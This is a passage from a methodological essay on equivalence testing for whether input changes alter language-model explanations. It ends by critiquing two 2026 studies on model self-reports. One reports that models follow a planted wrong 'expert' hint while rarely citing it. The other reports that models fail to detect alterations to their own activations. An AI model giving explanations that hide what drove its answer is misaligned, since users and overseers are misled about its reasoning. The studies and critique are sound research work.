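| first name | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| home town | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| hobby | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| marital status | 0.0045 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
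| nationality | 0.0052 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| university | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| gap year | 0.0110 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| referee | 0.0190 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| military service | 0.0470 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| age | 0.2100 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Nine factors pass without a correction. Only the first four pass with the Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.005 for every factor. Holm's method passes seven and stops at the referee factor.

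A related method by Hochberg starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 0.05, every factor passes. This first step is the same as the uncorrected test of the joint claim. Otherwise, the next largest p-value is compared with 0.05/2, and so on. Hochberg's method can pass more factors than Holm's, but its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or suitably positively dependent. Tests that share an original batch can violate this condition. If one factor raises the citation rate and another lowers it, an unusually high rate in the original batch makes the first effect look smaller and the second look larger. The resulting excess risk is usually slight, but Holm's method avoids it.

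A researcher who cares more about some factors than others can test each one at the full 5% instead of dividing it among them. The plan lists the factors in order of importance, for instance gender, then age, then nationality. The researcher tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. A false claim is possible only if the first factor in the list whose effect is truly large enough to matter passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The drawback is that an early failure ends the analysis, even if every later factor would have passed.

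### False discovery rates

The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong conclusions among the conclusions a researcher draws. For equivalence tests, it is the expected share of factors that matter among those declared negligible. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, then passes that factor and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, eight factors pass, including the referee. This method also assumes independence or suitable positive dependence. A version without that assumption divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, and passes seven factors here.

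Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for screening. A researcher with 200 candidate factors may only want to know which ones to stop investigating. If 150 pass, about seven of them might be expected to matter, which is tolerable if the list only guides further work, but not if an employer plans to tell applicants that nationality has no effect on the reasons they receive.

Under false discovery rate control, whether a factor passes also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the researcher adds ten edits that nobody suspected of having an effect, such as changing the date format, and all ten pass with tiny p-values. Military service now ranks 19th out of 20, so its threshold rises from 0.045 to 0.0475 and it passes, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed. Adding these edits would make Bonferroni stricter and leave Holm's results unchanged. Holm's method therefore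 seems the best default for a claim about particular factors.

### Comparing several values with each other

Sometimes no version of the input is the natural original to compare the others with. A researcher might give the same application seven different first names and ask which names lead to equivalent explanations. Testing every pair of names takes 21 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would divide the significance level by 21.

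Lauzon and Caffo proposed dividing the significance level by one less than the number of groups, which gives a divisor of six here. They reasoned that an equivalence test hardly ever passes when the true difference is far beyond the margin, so the correction only needs to cover differences close to it. If every pair of names truly differs by at least ten points, the worst case seemed to be citation rates spaced exactly ten points apart. Only the six neighbouring pairs then lie at the margin.

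But the rule is too lenient with four or more groups, as Davidson and Cribbie (2020) recount in *A More Powerful Familywise Error Control Procedure for Evaluating Mean Equivalence*. The mistake was to assume that every pair differs. If three names have a citation rate of 70% and the other four have 80%, 12 pairs lie exactly at the margin, twice as many as the rule allows for. Joachim Röhmel found the problem, and he, Lauzon and Caffo replaced the divisor with *k*²/4 for *k* groups in *Correction to "Easy Multiplicity Control in Equivalence Testing Using Two One-Sided Tests"* (Caffo, Lauzon and Röhmel, 2013). The new divisor is the largest possible number of pairs that differ by at least the margin but less than twice the margin. Three names cannot all differ from one another by that much, because the highest and the lowest would then be at least two margins apart.

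For seven names, the divisor is 12, and 80% power for each pair takes about 390 explanations per name, compared with 430 under Bonferroni. Davidson and Cribbie added Holm's and Hochberg's steps to the corrected rule. In simulations of 126 combinations of group numbers, sample sizes and true means, these stepwise versions had more power and kept the familywise error rate at or below 5%.

Lauzon and Caffo applied the original rule to the survival of cells in capsules under seven labelling conditions. Four of the pairs they reported as equivalent would have failed under the Bonferroni correction. Those four results need rechecking because the rule's divisor, six, was too small for seven groups.

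These smaller corrections don't apply when every changed version is compared with a single original. Lauzon and Caffo point out that their rule is then identical to Bonferroni. All ten factors in the job application could have effects exactly at the margin, so the correction has to cover all ten tests.

### Searching for factors that do matter

A search for hidden influences, like the automated one in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tests the null hypothesis that changing a factor has no effect on the explanation, which is the opposite of the null in an equivalence test. If 100 harmless factors were each tested at the 5% level, about five would look influential by chance, so the researcher uses a stricter level for each test. This is the right way to limit false positives, but it also makes real effects easier to miss, so the researcher shouldn't treat non-significant factors as harmless.

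When the null hypothesis is "no effect", correcting for multiple tests leaves more factors non-significant, including some that matter, because it makes the null hypothesis harder to reject. The table shows how often a factor with a true effect of ten points would be called harmless, with 219 explanations per version and a standard error of 3.4 points.

| Factors tested | Non-significant difference after Bonferroni | Equivalence within ten points after Bonferroni |
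|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 71% | 0.05% |

Adding factors to a search that corrects for multiple comparisons therefore makes it easier to miss each influential factor. A researcher who wanted to find no effect of gender could test it alongside 99 trivial edits, apply a standard correction, and report that only a few factors reached significance. A reader might see the correction as a sign of caution. With corrected equivalence tests, adding factors instead makes it harder to show that any of them has a negligible effect.

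A researcher who tests many factors should report a non-significant factor as "inconclusive" unless it also passes an equivalence test corrected for multiple comparisons. A researcher who wants to report both influential factors and those with negligible effects should correct each set of tests separately and state the error rate for each.

### Several reasons in one explanation

Explanations may cite experience, qualifications, skills, personality and fit with the team, and changing an uncited factor, such as the applicant's name, could affect how often they cite any of these reasons. Testing ten uncited factors against five reasons takes 50 equivalence tests, but these don't always require a multiple-comparisons correction for all 50.

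To support the claim that changing the name leaves the stated reasons unchanged, the change in each of the five citation rates must be within the margin. Because all five tests must pass, they need no correction for multiple testing, and the p-value for the name is the largest of its five TOST p-values. The researcher can then apply Holm's method to the ten p-values, one for each factor.

If each reason had a citation rate of 85% and the five scores were independent, 80% power for one factor at the 0.5% level would still take about 540 explanations per version. Citation rates near 50% would require more. The researcher can reduce the number needed by grouping reasons into fewer categories, or by using the corrected distance between the two sets of main reasons, which gives one test per factor.

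A researcher who picks one combination from the results to make a claim, such as "the name doesn't affect the citation of skills", has to correct for all 50 tests. The researcher doesn't need to correct if that combination was the only one in the plan.

### Changing all the factors at once

A researcher can write one edited version that changes all ten uncited factors and keeps the cited one, instead of writing ten versions. This requires only one equivalence test, with 219 explanations of each version rather than several thousand in total. The combined test also covers two possibilities that separate tests miss.

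Small effects add up. Suppose each of ten factors lowers the rate at which explanations cite experience by four percentage points. Each effect is negligible at a ten-point margin, but together they could lower the rate by 40 points, from 85% to 45%. The joint claim that no single factor matters would then be true, yet an applicant who differs on all ten factors would receive quite different reasons.

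The other is that factors may matter only in combination. Suppose the original application is from a man of 30, and the model cites experience in 85% of its explanations. The rate is the same for a woman of 30 and for a man of 55, but it falls to 65% for a woman of 55. Changing gender or age alone has no effect, while changing both lowers the rate by 20 points. With *c*<sub>00</sub> for the original rate, *c*<sub>10</sub> and *c*<sub>01</sub> for the rates after each single change and *c*<sub>11</sub> for the rate after both, the interaction is

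$$I = c_{11} - c_{10} - c_{01} + c_{00} = 65 - 85 - 85 + 85 = -20$$

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with one alternative value each they allow 1,023 changed versions, so testing every combination is rarely practical.

Changing all ten factors at once can miss effects that cancel each other out. If the new name raises the citation rate by 20 points and the new home town lowers it by 20, the joint change has no effect and the test passes. If the test fails, any of the ten factors could be responsible. The researcher can change half of them, then half of the half that shows an effect, and usually find a single responsible factor in about four rounds. This search can go wrong if several factors contribute or if the effect requires a combination of factors that the halving separates. A joint edit also rewrites much of the application, so the placebo edits have to be equally extensive.

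A factorial design is a compromise between the two approaches. The researcher changes a random half of the ten factors for each explanation. Then, for each factor, the researcher compares the explanations where it was changed with those where it wasn't, so every explanation contributes to all ten comparisons. If the factors add little variation, about 760 explanations would give the test of each factor 80% power after a Bonferroni correction. Separate edits would require over 3,000.

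The factorial design measures each factor's effect averaged over the settings of the others. In the example with gender and age, both would show an average effect of −10 points. The design can also estimate interactions between pairs of factors, but estimating them as precisely as the average effects takes about four times as many explanations. In practice, it mainly requires edits that can be combined freely, which is easy for an application built from a template and difficult for a long narrative.

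A sensible plan for a study with few resources is to separately test each factor that raises a specific concern, such as gender, and add one test that changes all the uncited factors at once. If all these tests pass, any effects that cancel each other out in the joint test would have to involve factors that raised no specific concern.

### Unlisted factors and late choices

Equivalence tests cover only the factors and values that the researcher changed. Passing tests on ten factors provides no evidence about an eleventh, such as the length of the application, a spelling mistake or the order of the candidates. Replacing Emily with Laura doesn't show what would happen with Fatima. The claim that a stated reason depends on experience *alone* rules out an effect from everything else in the input, so no list of tests can fully establish it. The report should name the factors and values that were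 tested.

A broader edit can test some factors that the researcher did not list. The researcher keeps the statement about ten years of experience and takes the rest of the application from another real applicant for the same job. This changes the writing style, length and many other details at once. The effects of these changes can still cancel out, and some of the borrowed details may themselves be legitimate reasons, so repeating the edit with many different applicants is more informative than using one.

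Adding factors to the list after reading the explanations can raise the rate of false passes, because the same chance variation that makes a factor seem to have no effect also helps it pass the test. A researcher might change 20 factors, notice that the new hobby seems to have made no difference, and test only the hobby. If all 20 factors have true effects exactly at the margin and the tests are independent, choosing the factor with the smallest observed difference and testing it at 5% on the same explanations gives a false pass about 64% of the time.

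Correcting for all 20 factors would solve this, but only if the researcher knows how many were considered. Someone who reads explanations in search of stable patterns has considered an unknown number of possibilities. It is safer to use the first batch only to choose factors, write down the choice, and run the tests on new explanations. Chance patterns in the first batch then don't affect the result, and the correction only needs to cover the chosen factors. If the conclusion is meant to apply to job applications in general, the tests should also use new applications.

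## Bayesian alternatives

When changing an applicant's first name raised the citation of experience by 3 points with a standard error of 4, TOST at a ten-point margin gave a p-value of 0.04. TOST only limits the risk of falsely concluding equivalence. It doesn't give the probability of any hypothesis, so an employer can't conclude from this p-value that the effect is 96% likely to be negligible.

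To get such a probability, the researcher needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size is before the data are collected. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution, which describes the updated plausibility of each effect size.

### The probability inside the margins

Psychologists call the range between the margins the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) compares this region with the 95% highest density interval, the set of values with the highest posterior density that together hold 95% of the probability. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts the null value for practical purposes. If the whole interval lies outside, the researcher rejects the null value. Otherwise, the question remains open.

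With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, the posterior for the name's effect is a normal distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Its 95% interval runs from −4.8 to +10.8, so the result under Kruschke's rule is inconclusive, although TOST showed equivalence. Kruschke's rule is stricter here because TOST uses a narrower, 90% interval.

Schwaferts and Augustin, in *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, also discuss a rule that uses the whole posterior. With a flat prior, the probability inside the margins is

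$$P(-m < \Delta < m \mid \text{data}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-\hat\Delta}{SE}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-m-\hat\Delta}{SE}\right)$$

For the name this is 96%. The formula equals one minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values, so the employer's reading happens to be right, but only under a flat prior. That prior treats a first name as equally likely to change the citation rate by 60 points as by one, which few people would believe.

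Readers who choose different margins can use the same posterior. Kruschke, quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, suggests reporting the share of the posterior inside the region for several widths. For the name, the share is 30% for a margin of two points, 67% for five and 96% for ten.

The verdict from a highest density interval can depend on the scale of measurement. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that correctly judges whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47. Its owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so they reject guessing. On the odds scale, the interval overlaps the range that counts as guessing, so they must suspend judgement, although the data, prior and range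 are the same. Etz and colleagues recommend an interval that leaves out equal probability at each end, which gives the same verdict on every scale. The problem matters for rarely cited reasons because their posteriors are usually lopsided.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* gives the standard relation:

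$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

If one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, the other has to specify which effects are plausible if it isn't. Suppose they follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *s*. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is then

$$BF = \sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2}{SE^2}}\ \exp\left(-\frac{\hat\Delta^2}{2\,SE^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+SE^2}\right)$$

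A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of zero effect means that the data were five times as probable under zero effect as under the alternative. A value near 1 means that the data hardly distinguish the two. TOST does not compare the probability of the data under these two hypotheses, and it can never support an effect of exactly zero.

A Bayes factor can also compare effects inside the margins with effects outside them. This Bayes factor equals the posterior odds that the effect is inside the margins divided by the prior odds. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) uses the link between the two approaches to compute Bayes factors from the output of standard Bayesian software.

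The table applies both kinds to the name's effect of 3 points, with a standard error of 4 and a ten-point margin.

| Prior standard deviation (points) | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Posterior probability inside the margins | Bayes factor for inside the margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 99.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 97.7% | 19 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 96.5% | 44 |
| 60 | 11.4 | 96.0% | 157 |

The posterior probability barely depends on the prior here, but the Bayes factors change by roughly a factor of ten, and in the opposite direction. A wide prior makes large effects plausible in advance, so the posterior probability of a negligible effect falls slightly. But the alternative hypothesis then puts more probability on large shifts that didn't occur, which moves the Bayes factor towards the null. A researcher who picks a very wide prior to be neutral is therefore favouring the null.

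In the nurse experiment, the citation of age rose by ten points. The Bayes factor is 2.5 in favour of zero effect over an alternative with a standard deviation of 50 points. This fairly compares zero with mostly very large effects, but it does not rule out an effect of ten points, which fits the data better than either hypothesis.

### Simulation comparisons

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023) compared TOST, Kruschke's rule and the Bayes factor for effects inside the margins in *Decisions about equivalence*. According to their synopsis, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, two groups of 50, 100, 250 or 500 differed by 0 to 0.5 standard deviations, and the margin was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The Bayesian methods used three widths of a heavy-tailed prior, and the threshold for the Bayes factor was 3 or 10.

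With small samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule never declared equivalence. They generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful, even at margins of 0.2 or 0.3. The Bayes factor detected true equivalence more often but also declared false equivalence more often. Linde and colleagues recommended it, especially for small samples.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the extra power came from the extra errors. They reran the study with 25,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, and adjusted the Bayesian methods until each declared equivalence 5% of the time when the true effect was exactly at the margin. The two Bayesian methods then performed almost identically to each other and to a frequentist test that is more powerful than TOST in small samples. TOST still had little power when the sample or the margin was small, but otherwise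 it matched the others. The width of the prior no longer made a visible difference.

Keeping the false equivalence rate at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the scenario. Campbell and Gustafson note that with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, Linde and colleagues had observed false equivalence rates above 60% at the smallest margin. Kruschke's rule was too strict, with a rate well below 5%.

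The name example shows how such high rates arise. With a prior standard deviation of 60 points, only 13% of the prior lies within ten points of zero. If the observed effect is exactly ten points, the posterior probability of a negligible effect is about 50%. The increase from 13% to 50% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 6.7 in favour of equivalence, even though the estimate equals the margin. If the true effect is ten points, a Bayes factor threshold of 3 falsely declares equivalence about 69% of the time.

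In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues reply that results for calibrated methods have little bearing on how researchers use them in practice. This reasonably defends their original comparison, which used typical thresholds. For uncited factors, however, the same point is a reason to avoid those thresholds, because falsely concluding equivalence is the error that would wrongly reassure someone who relies on the explanation.

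Campbell and Gustafson also explain the different justification for Bayes factors, which minimise the average loss from errors if true effects follow the prior. If negligible and meaningful effects are equally likely beforehand, and false equivalence is 20 times as bad as missing true equivalence, the right threshold is 20. A researcher who can defend these assumptions doesn't need to limit the false equivalence rate to 5%. Otherwise, the researcher should simulate that rate at the margin and raise the threshold until the rate is acceptable.

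### Pooling many factors

A Bayesian analysis can also learn its prior from the data. Suppose a researcher tests many uncited factors with few explanations of each. Analysing every factor separately gives noisy estimates, while averaging them all into one hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which a hierarchical model estimates the individual effects together with their spread, and pulls each estimate towards the centre of the group. If the true effects are centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, the pooled estimate and its variance are

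$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{s^2}{s^2+SE^2}\,\hat\Delta \qquad\qquad V = \frac{s^2\,SE^2}{s^2+SE^2}$$

The noisier the measurement, the more the model shrinks it.

Matton and colleagues use a model of this kind because effects estimated from small samples vary a lot and large samples of responses are expensive. Each edit has a regression coefficient that describes how it changes the log-odds of each answer. Coefficients for concepts in the same category share a normal prior centred on zero, and the model learns the prior's spread from the data. This assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size but not necessarily in the same direction, since gender may favour Candidate A in one question and Candidate B in another.

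Sharing information within a category helps only if the category has enough concepts. GPT-4o had sorted the concepts in the social-bias questions into 40 categories averaging fewer than seven concepts each, so the researchers merged them into three: behaviour, context and identity. They use this statistical model to estimate effects on the models' answers, but their citation rates are observed shares, with no pooling.

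Broad categories can contain exceptions. Context concepts mostly had little effect on the answers, but in the question about the man and woman who stay behind after a party, the time relative to the party had an effect of 0.40 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. That estimate remained large after pooling, but with fewer responses, pooling would have pulled it further towards the mostly small effects of the other context concepts.

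Matton and colleagues observed shrinkage in their overall faithfulness scores, which come from a second hierarchical model. The scores rose as they added questions, until they had about 15, and they attribute this to a prior centred on zero. The prior made their conclusions cautious, because zero is a bad faithfulness score. But a researcher claiming equivalence hopes to find zero, so the same shrinkage makes that claim easier to support.

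### When the prior supplies the conclusion

Suppose changing an uncited factor shifts the citation rate by 12 points, with a standard error of 6. The 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the factor fails TOST at a ten-point margin. If a hierarchical model gives the factor's effect a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, the weight on the data is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the posterior mean is 2.4 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to +8, so the factor passes Kruschke's rule.

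The conclusion comes from the prior, which put 99.9% of the probability inside the margins before any data were seen. The data slightly lowered the probability that the effect is negligible, to 99.8%, and the Bayes factor is about 2.7 against equivalence.

The error rates are just as bad. With this prior and standard error, the factor passes whenever the observed shift is below about 24 points, which happens 99% of the time if the true effect is 10 points and 73% if it is 20.

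A defender of pooling can reply that a prior learned from many similar factors is itself evidence. Suppose 100 factors have true effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 6 points. About seven factors will show a shift of at least 12 points in either direction, and nearly all of those seven will have true effects smaller than 10 points. Someone who knows this but takes a 12-point shift at face value is ignoring relevant information.

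This reply is correct for a factor drawn at random from the group. But TOST limits the error rate for every factor, while pooling limits only the average across factors, and most of the errors occur for factors that differ from the rest. Researchers usually test gender because they suspect it differs from factors like the date format or the font. If they pool it with 99 trivial edits, the statistical model will treat a real effect of gender as probable noise.

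How far to trust a learned prior also depends on how well the other factors determine its spread. Suppose the prior comes from 100 other factors, each measured with a standard error of 6 points. Their observed effects would have a variance of about 45, of which 36 is noise. Allowing for sampling error in that variance, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 0 to 5 points. At 5 points, the posterior interval for the disputed factor becomes −3 to +12, and the factor no longer passes. If the standard error for the other factors had been 1 point, the plausible range would be 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the disputed factor would pass across that whole range. In this example, the factor fails once the prior standard deviation exceeds about 3.9 points, a threshold worth reporting beside the pooled result.

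The shape of the prior also matters, because a normal distribution gives large effects almost no probability. If 96% of factors instead had very small effects and 4% had effects with a standard deviation of 12 points, with the overall standard deviation still 3, the probability that the disputed effect lies outside the margins would rise from 0.2% to about 3.5%. Even 100 factors would include only about four from the second group, so the data would provide little evidence for one shape over the other.

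A researcher who pools factors should decide which ones belong together before seeing the results, estimate the prior from effects on explanations rather than answers, and exclude the disputed factor from that estimate. The report should also give the unpooled interval. If only the pooled analysis passes, the conclusion that the factor is probably negligible depends on its resemblance to other negligible factors.

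More data can resolve the dispute over this factor. Collecting nine times as many explanations of both versions of the same item would cut the standard error of the factor's estimated effect from 6 points to 2. TOST, which needs no prior, would then pass about 98% of the time if the true effect is 2.4 points and almost never if it is 12.

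## Two 2026 studies of models' self-reports

Two studies from late summer 2026 report near-zero effects on language models' self-reports. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh asks whether an explanation depends on a misleading hint that it doesn't mention. Ferrara asks whether models can tell that someone has altered their internal state. Although neither study compares a model's stated reasons before and after an edit to the input, both had to choose a control, an outcome and a margin, and those choices largely determine what their results mean.

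### A hint that explanations rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and put one sentence before each: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The named option was always wrong. Each model answered every question with and without this hint, then explained its answer to the hinted version.

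| Model | Rise in choosing the named option (points) | Explanations that cite the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37% |

With a 5% cut-off, the hint counts as uncited for every model except Qwen3-8B. That model mentioned the hint in 3% of explanations after following it and in 17% after resisting it, apparently to disagree with the expert.

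An explanation can depend on a hint without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh keeps the answer at option X and changes the hint to name another wrong option. If the answer could vary, the explanation would trivially depend on the hint, because a hint that moves the answer by 65 points is bound to change the reasons too. The study therefore tests only the hint's direct effect on the explanation.

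This design has the confound described earlier, because changing the hint alters both which option it names and whether it agrees with the answer. If the answer is B, a study could separate the two by comparing hints for C and D, which name different options but both contradict the answer. The confound is less of a problem for a claim of no effect than for a claim of an effect, because if changing both things at once doesn't change the explanation, neither affects it, unless their effects cancel out.

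### A scale on which the hint's own effect is 1

The main outcome is the model's probability distribution over the first word of its explanation. Let *p*<sub>w</sub> be the probability of word *w* with the original hint, *p′*<sub>w</sub> its probability with the other hint, and *p\**<sub>w</sub> its probability after the experimenter edits the model's internal state. The score is

$$M = \frac{\sum_w (p^*_w - p_w)\,u_w}{\sum_w (p'_w - p_w)\,u_w} \qquad\qquad u_w = \log p'_w - \log p_w$$

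An edit that changes nothing scores 0, and an edit that has the same effect as changing the hint itself scores 1. Suppose the explanation can start with only two words, whose probabilities are 60% and 40% under the original hint and 50% each under the other hint. An edit that moves them to 59% and 41% scores 0.1, because it moves them a tenth of the way to 50% each. With a larger vocabulary, the score excludes changes unrelated to the hint's own effect, so an edit can change the distribution and still score 0.

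The score measures how much of the hint's effect on the explanation passes through the part of the model that the experimenter edited. A relative margin normally compares the effect of the uncited factor with that of the cited one, but this score uses the effect of the uncited factor itself (the hint) as its unit. Changing the hint therefore scores 1 by definition, however much or little the explanation changes, so the score cannot show that the hint's effect is negligible.

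The size of the full effect has to come from elsewhere. Early work on Qwen3-1.7B put the difference between the two hints at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.074 nats. With two possible words, this would correspond to moving the probability of one of them from 50% to about 69%. Eftekharizadeh considers the difference small, but it is not negligible for someone who wants the explanation to ignore the hint.

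Dividing by the full effect also fails when that effect is close to zero. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) applies TOST to a similar ratio in models that choose actions, and warns that the test becomes uninformative in this case.

### The "practical zero" check

In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh finds directions in the model's internal state that correspond to the option named in the hint. These directions account for 94% to 97% of the change in that state when the hint changes. One edit erases the part of the state along such a direction, and another replaces it with the value it would have under the other hint. Eftekharizadeh then repeats both edits with two control directions. One comes from the same procedure with scrambled labels, so it carries no information about the hint, and the other is a random direction typical of the model's states.

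The table gives the effects of editing the hint direction, as percentages of the effect of really changing the hint, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Erasing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to +0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to +0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 (+0.22 to +0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to +0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.015 to +0.013) | +0.012 (+0.001 to +0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.01) | +0.05 (+0.02 to +0.08) |

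To count as specific to the hint, an effect has to differ significantly from zero, and the control's effect has to be less than half as large. The ratio of the two effects becomes unstable when the hint direction has almost no effect. For erasure in Qwen3-1.7B, it ranged from 23 to 124. Eftekharizadeh therefore adds a check on a fixed scale: the 95% interval for the control direction must lie within ±0.10, or 10% of the effect of actually changing the hint. This amounts to an equivalence test of the control at the 2.5% level.

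Every control passed in all four models. The check doesn't test the hint, so these passes aren't evidence that the hint has practically no effect.

The margin is also too wide to be of much use here. In Llama-3.2-3B, which showed the largest effect, the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the hint direction's effect, but the check still counts this control's effect as practically zero because both effects are far below the 10% margin. Eftekharizadeh fixed the margin before reading the test data but doesn't justify its size. *Making two action heads agree* justifies its 2% margin better, because controls with no true effect stayed within 1.44% and the weakest mechanism it treats as real had an effect of 5.93%.

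The hint direction would also pass at a margin of 10%, since none of its intervals extends past 0.35%. Passing would still not show that the hint has no effect on explanations, because the edit changes only one direction at one position in the text. The hint remains in the prompt, and the model can still use it by other routes. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that dependence on the hint is "not established" for the pathway tested.

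Only replacement in Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion. The edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one, so the larger effect might reflect a larger edit.

### Two per cent or four?

Another experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* comes closer to bounding an effect of the hint. Eftekharizadeh copied Qwen3-1.7B's internal states from the run in which it answered a question into the run in which it explained the answer. If these states carry the hint's influence, states from a run with the other hint should move the explanation further towards that hint than states from a run with the original hint.

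The first attempt moved the score by 0.194 with the original hint's states and by 0.189 with the other hint's states. Because these results were nearly equal, they revealed an error in which states were copied to the wrong words. Either result alone would have looked like a fifth of the hint's natural effect. After a correction, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

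Eftekharizadeh writes that the interval still allows a hint-specific effect of about ±2% of the natural effect, although its lower end is −4.1%. The main text gives the interval for the full difference between the two sources, but the ±2% refers to half that difference, which is how the appendix defines the hint-specific effect. The interval for the half runs from −0.020 to +0.011. Both intervals are correct for the quantities they describe. With a margin of 3%, the half difference would pass an equivalence test and the full difference would fail.

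The full difference is the better choice for a claim about changing the hint, because it compares one hint with the other, just as Δ compares two versions of an input. Using it, the data rule out differences much above 4% in either direction. The data come from only 40 questions and one model, and cover only the states that Eftekharizadeh copied.

### Exact zeros under greedy decoding

Eftekharizadeh also scored the models' explanations by comparing how probable each one is under the two hints. The effect of an edit is the difference between the scores of the explanations written with and without it. On Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of the 1,164 effects were exactly zero.

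The zeros come from greedy decoding. Suppose a model's most probable first word has a probability of 60% and the second most probable has 30%. If an edit changes these to 52% and 38%, the first word stays the same. If no later word changes either, the two texts are identical and the effect is exactly zero, although the edit moved both probabilities by eight points. If the model had sampled its words at a temperature of 1, eight explanations in 100 would have started differently.

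The 1,164 effects cover 194 questions, three directions and two kinds of edit, erasure and replacement. Of the 38 nonzero effects, 12 came from erasing the hint direction, 11 from erasing the scrambled-label direction and 14 from erasing the random direction. The remaining one came from replacing the hint direction. For replacement along either control direction, every effect was zero, so the bootstrap interval ran from 0 to 0.

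Eftekharizadeh refuses to call this equivalence and attributes the zeros to a coarse outcome measure. One deliberately large edit did change the text, which showed that the editing mechanism works but not that the text score can detect edits of the size used in the experiment. Strengthening the edits until the text changed would have meant searching for a result, so Eftekharizadeh declined to do it.

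This is the right decision for a study of what happens inside the model. But for users who only ever receive greedy explanations, an edit that leaves the text identical has no effect on what they read, and a researcher could make that narrower claim. The evidence should be an exact bound on the share of questions with a non-zero effect, not the 0-to-0 interval. If none of 194 questions shows an effect, the true share is below about 1.5%, and if 12 do, it is below about 10%. These bounds apply to edits of the model's state and don't measure how often the text would change if the hint itself changed.

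### Asking models whether something has changed

Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight openly available models and asked each one whether its computation had changed. In paired sham runs, the model received the same question with no alteration. The outcome is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counted as half. If *h* is the share of altered runs in which the model answers "yes" and *f* is the share of unaltered ones, then for yes-or-no answers

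$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{h - f}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 is chance. Over 11,216 pairs, *h* exceeded *f* by 0.0014, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5007.

Ferrara inverted TOST to find how large an advantage the data allow, rather than setting a margin in advance. The data rule out an advantage of 0.15 percentage points at p < 0.0001 and 0.11 points at p < 0.05, but not 0.10 points (p = 0.081). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" because nobody chose them beforehand as the smallest effect that matters. The distinction has little practical importance here, since an advantage of 0.1 points means ordering one more case in a thousand correctly, and Ferrara argues plausibly that no monitoring scheme could use so weak a signal.

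The conclusion describes the reports as "indistinguishable from random guessing", which is less careful than the statistics. The 95% interval for *d′*, another measure of discrimination, runs from 0.0017 to 0.0062 and excludes zero, so on these data the advantage over guessing is statistically significant but negligible in size.

The abstract also presents the bound alongside a claim about all eight models, although the 11,216 pairs come from only two, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other six had between 10 and 88 pairs each. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.482 over 56 pairs. If its answers were independent, those data would rule out only differences larger than about ten points. For these six models, the absence of a significant difference is inconclusive.

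### The positive control and the missing answers

To show that the measurement can detect a signal, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations. It answered correctly on all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 runs with alterations absent from its training. A simple classifier that read the activations directly identified alterations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, against 50% by chance, so the information was present in both models.

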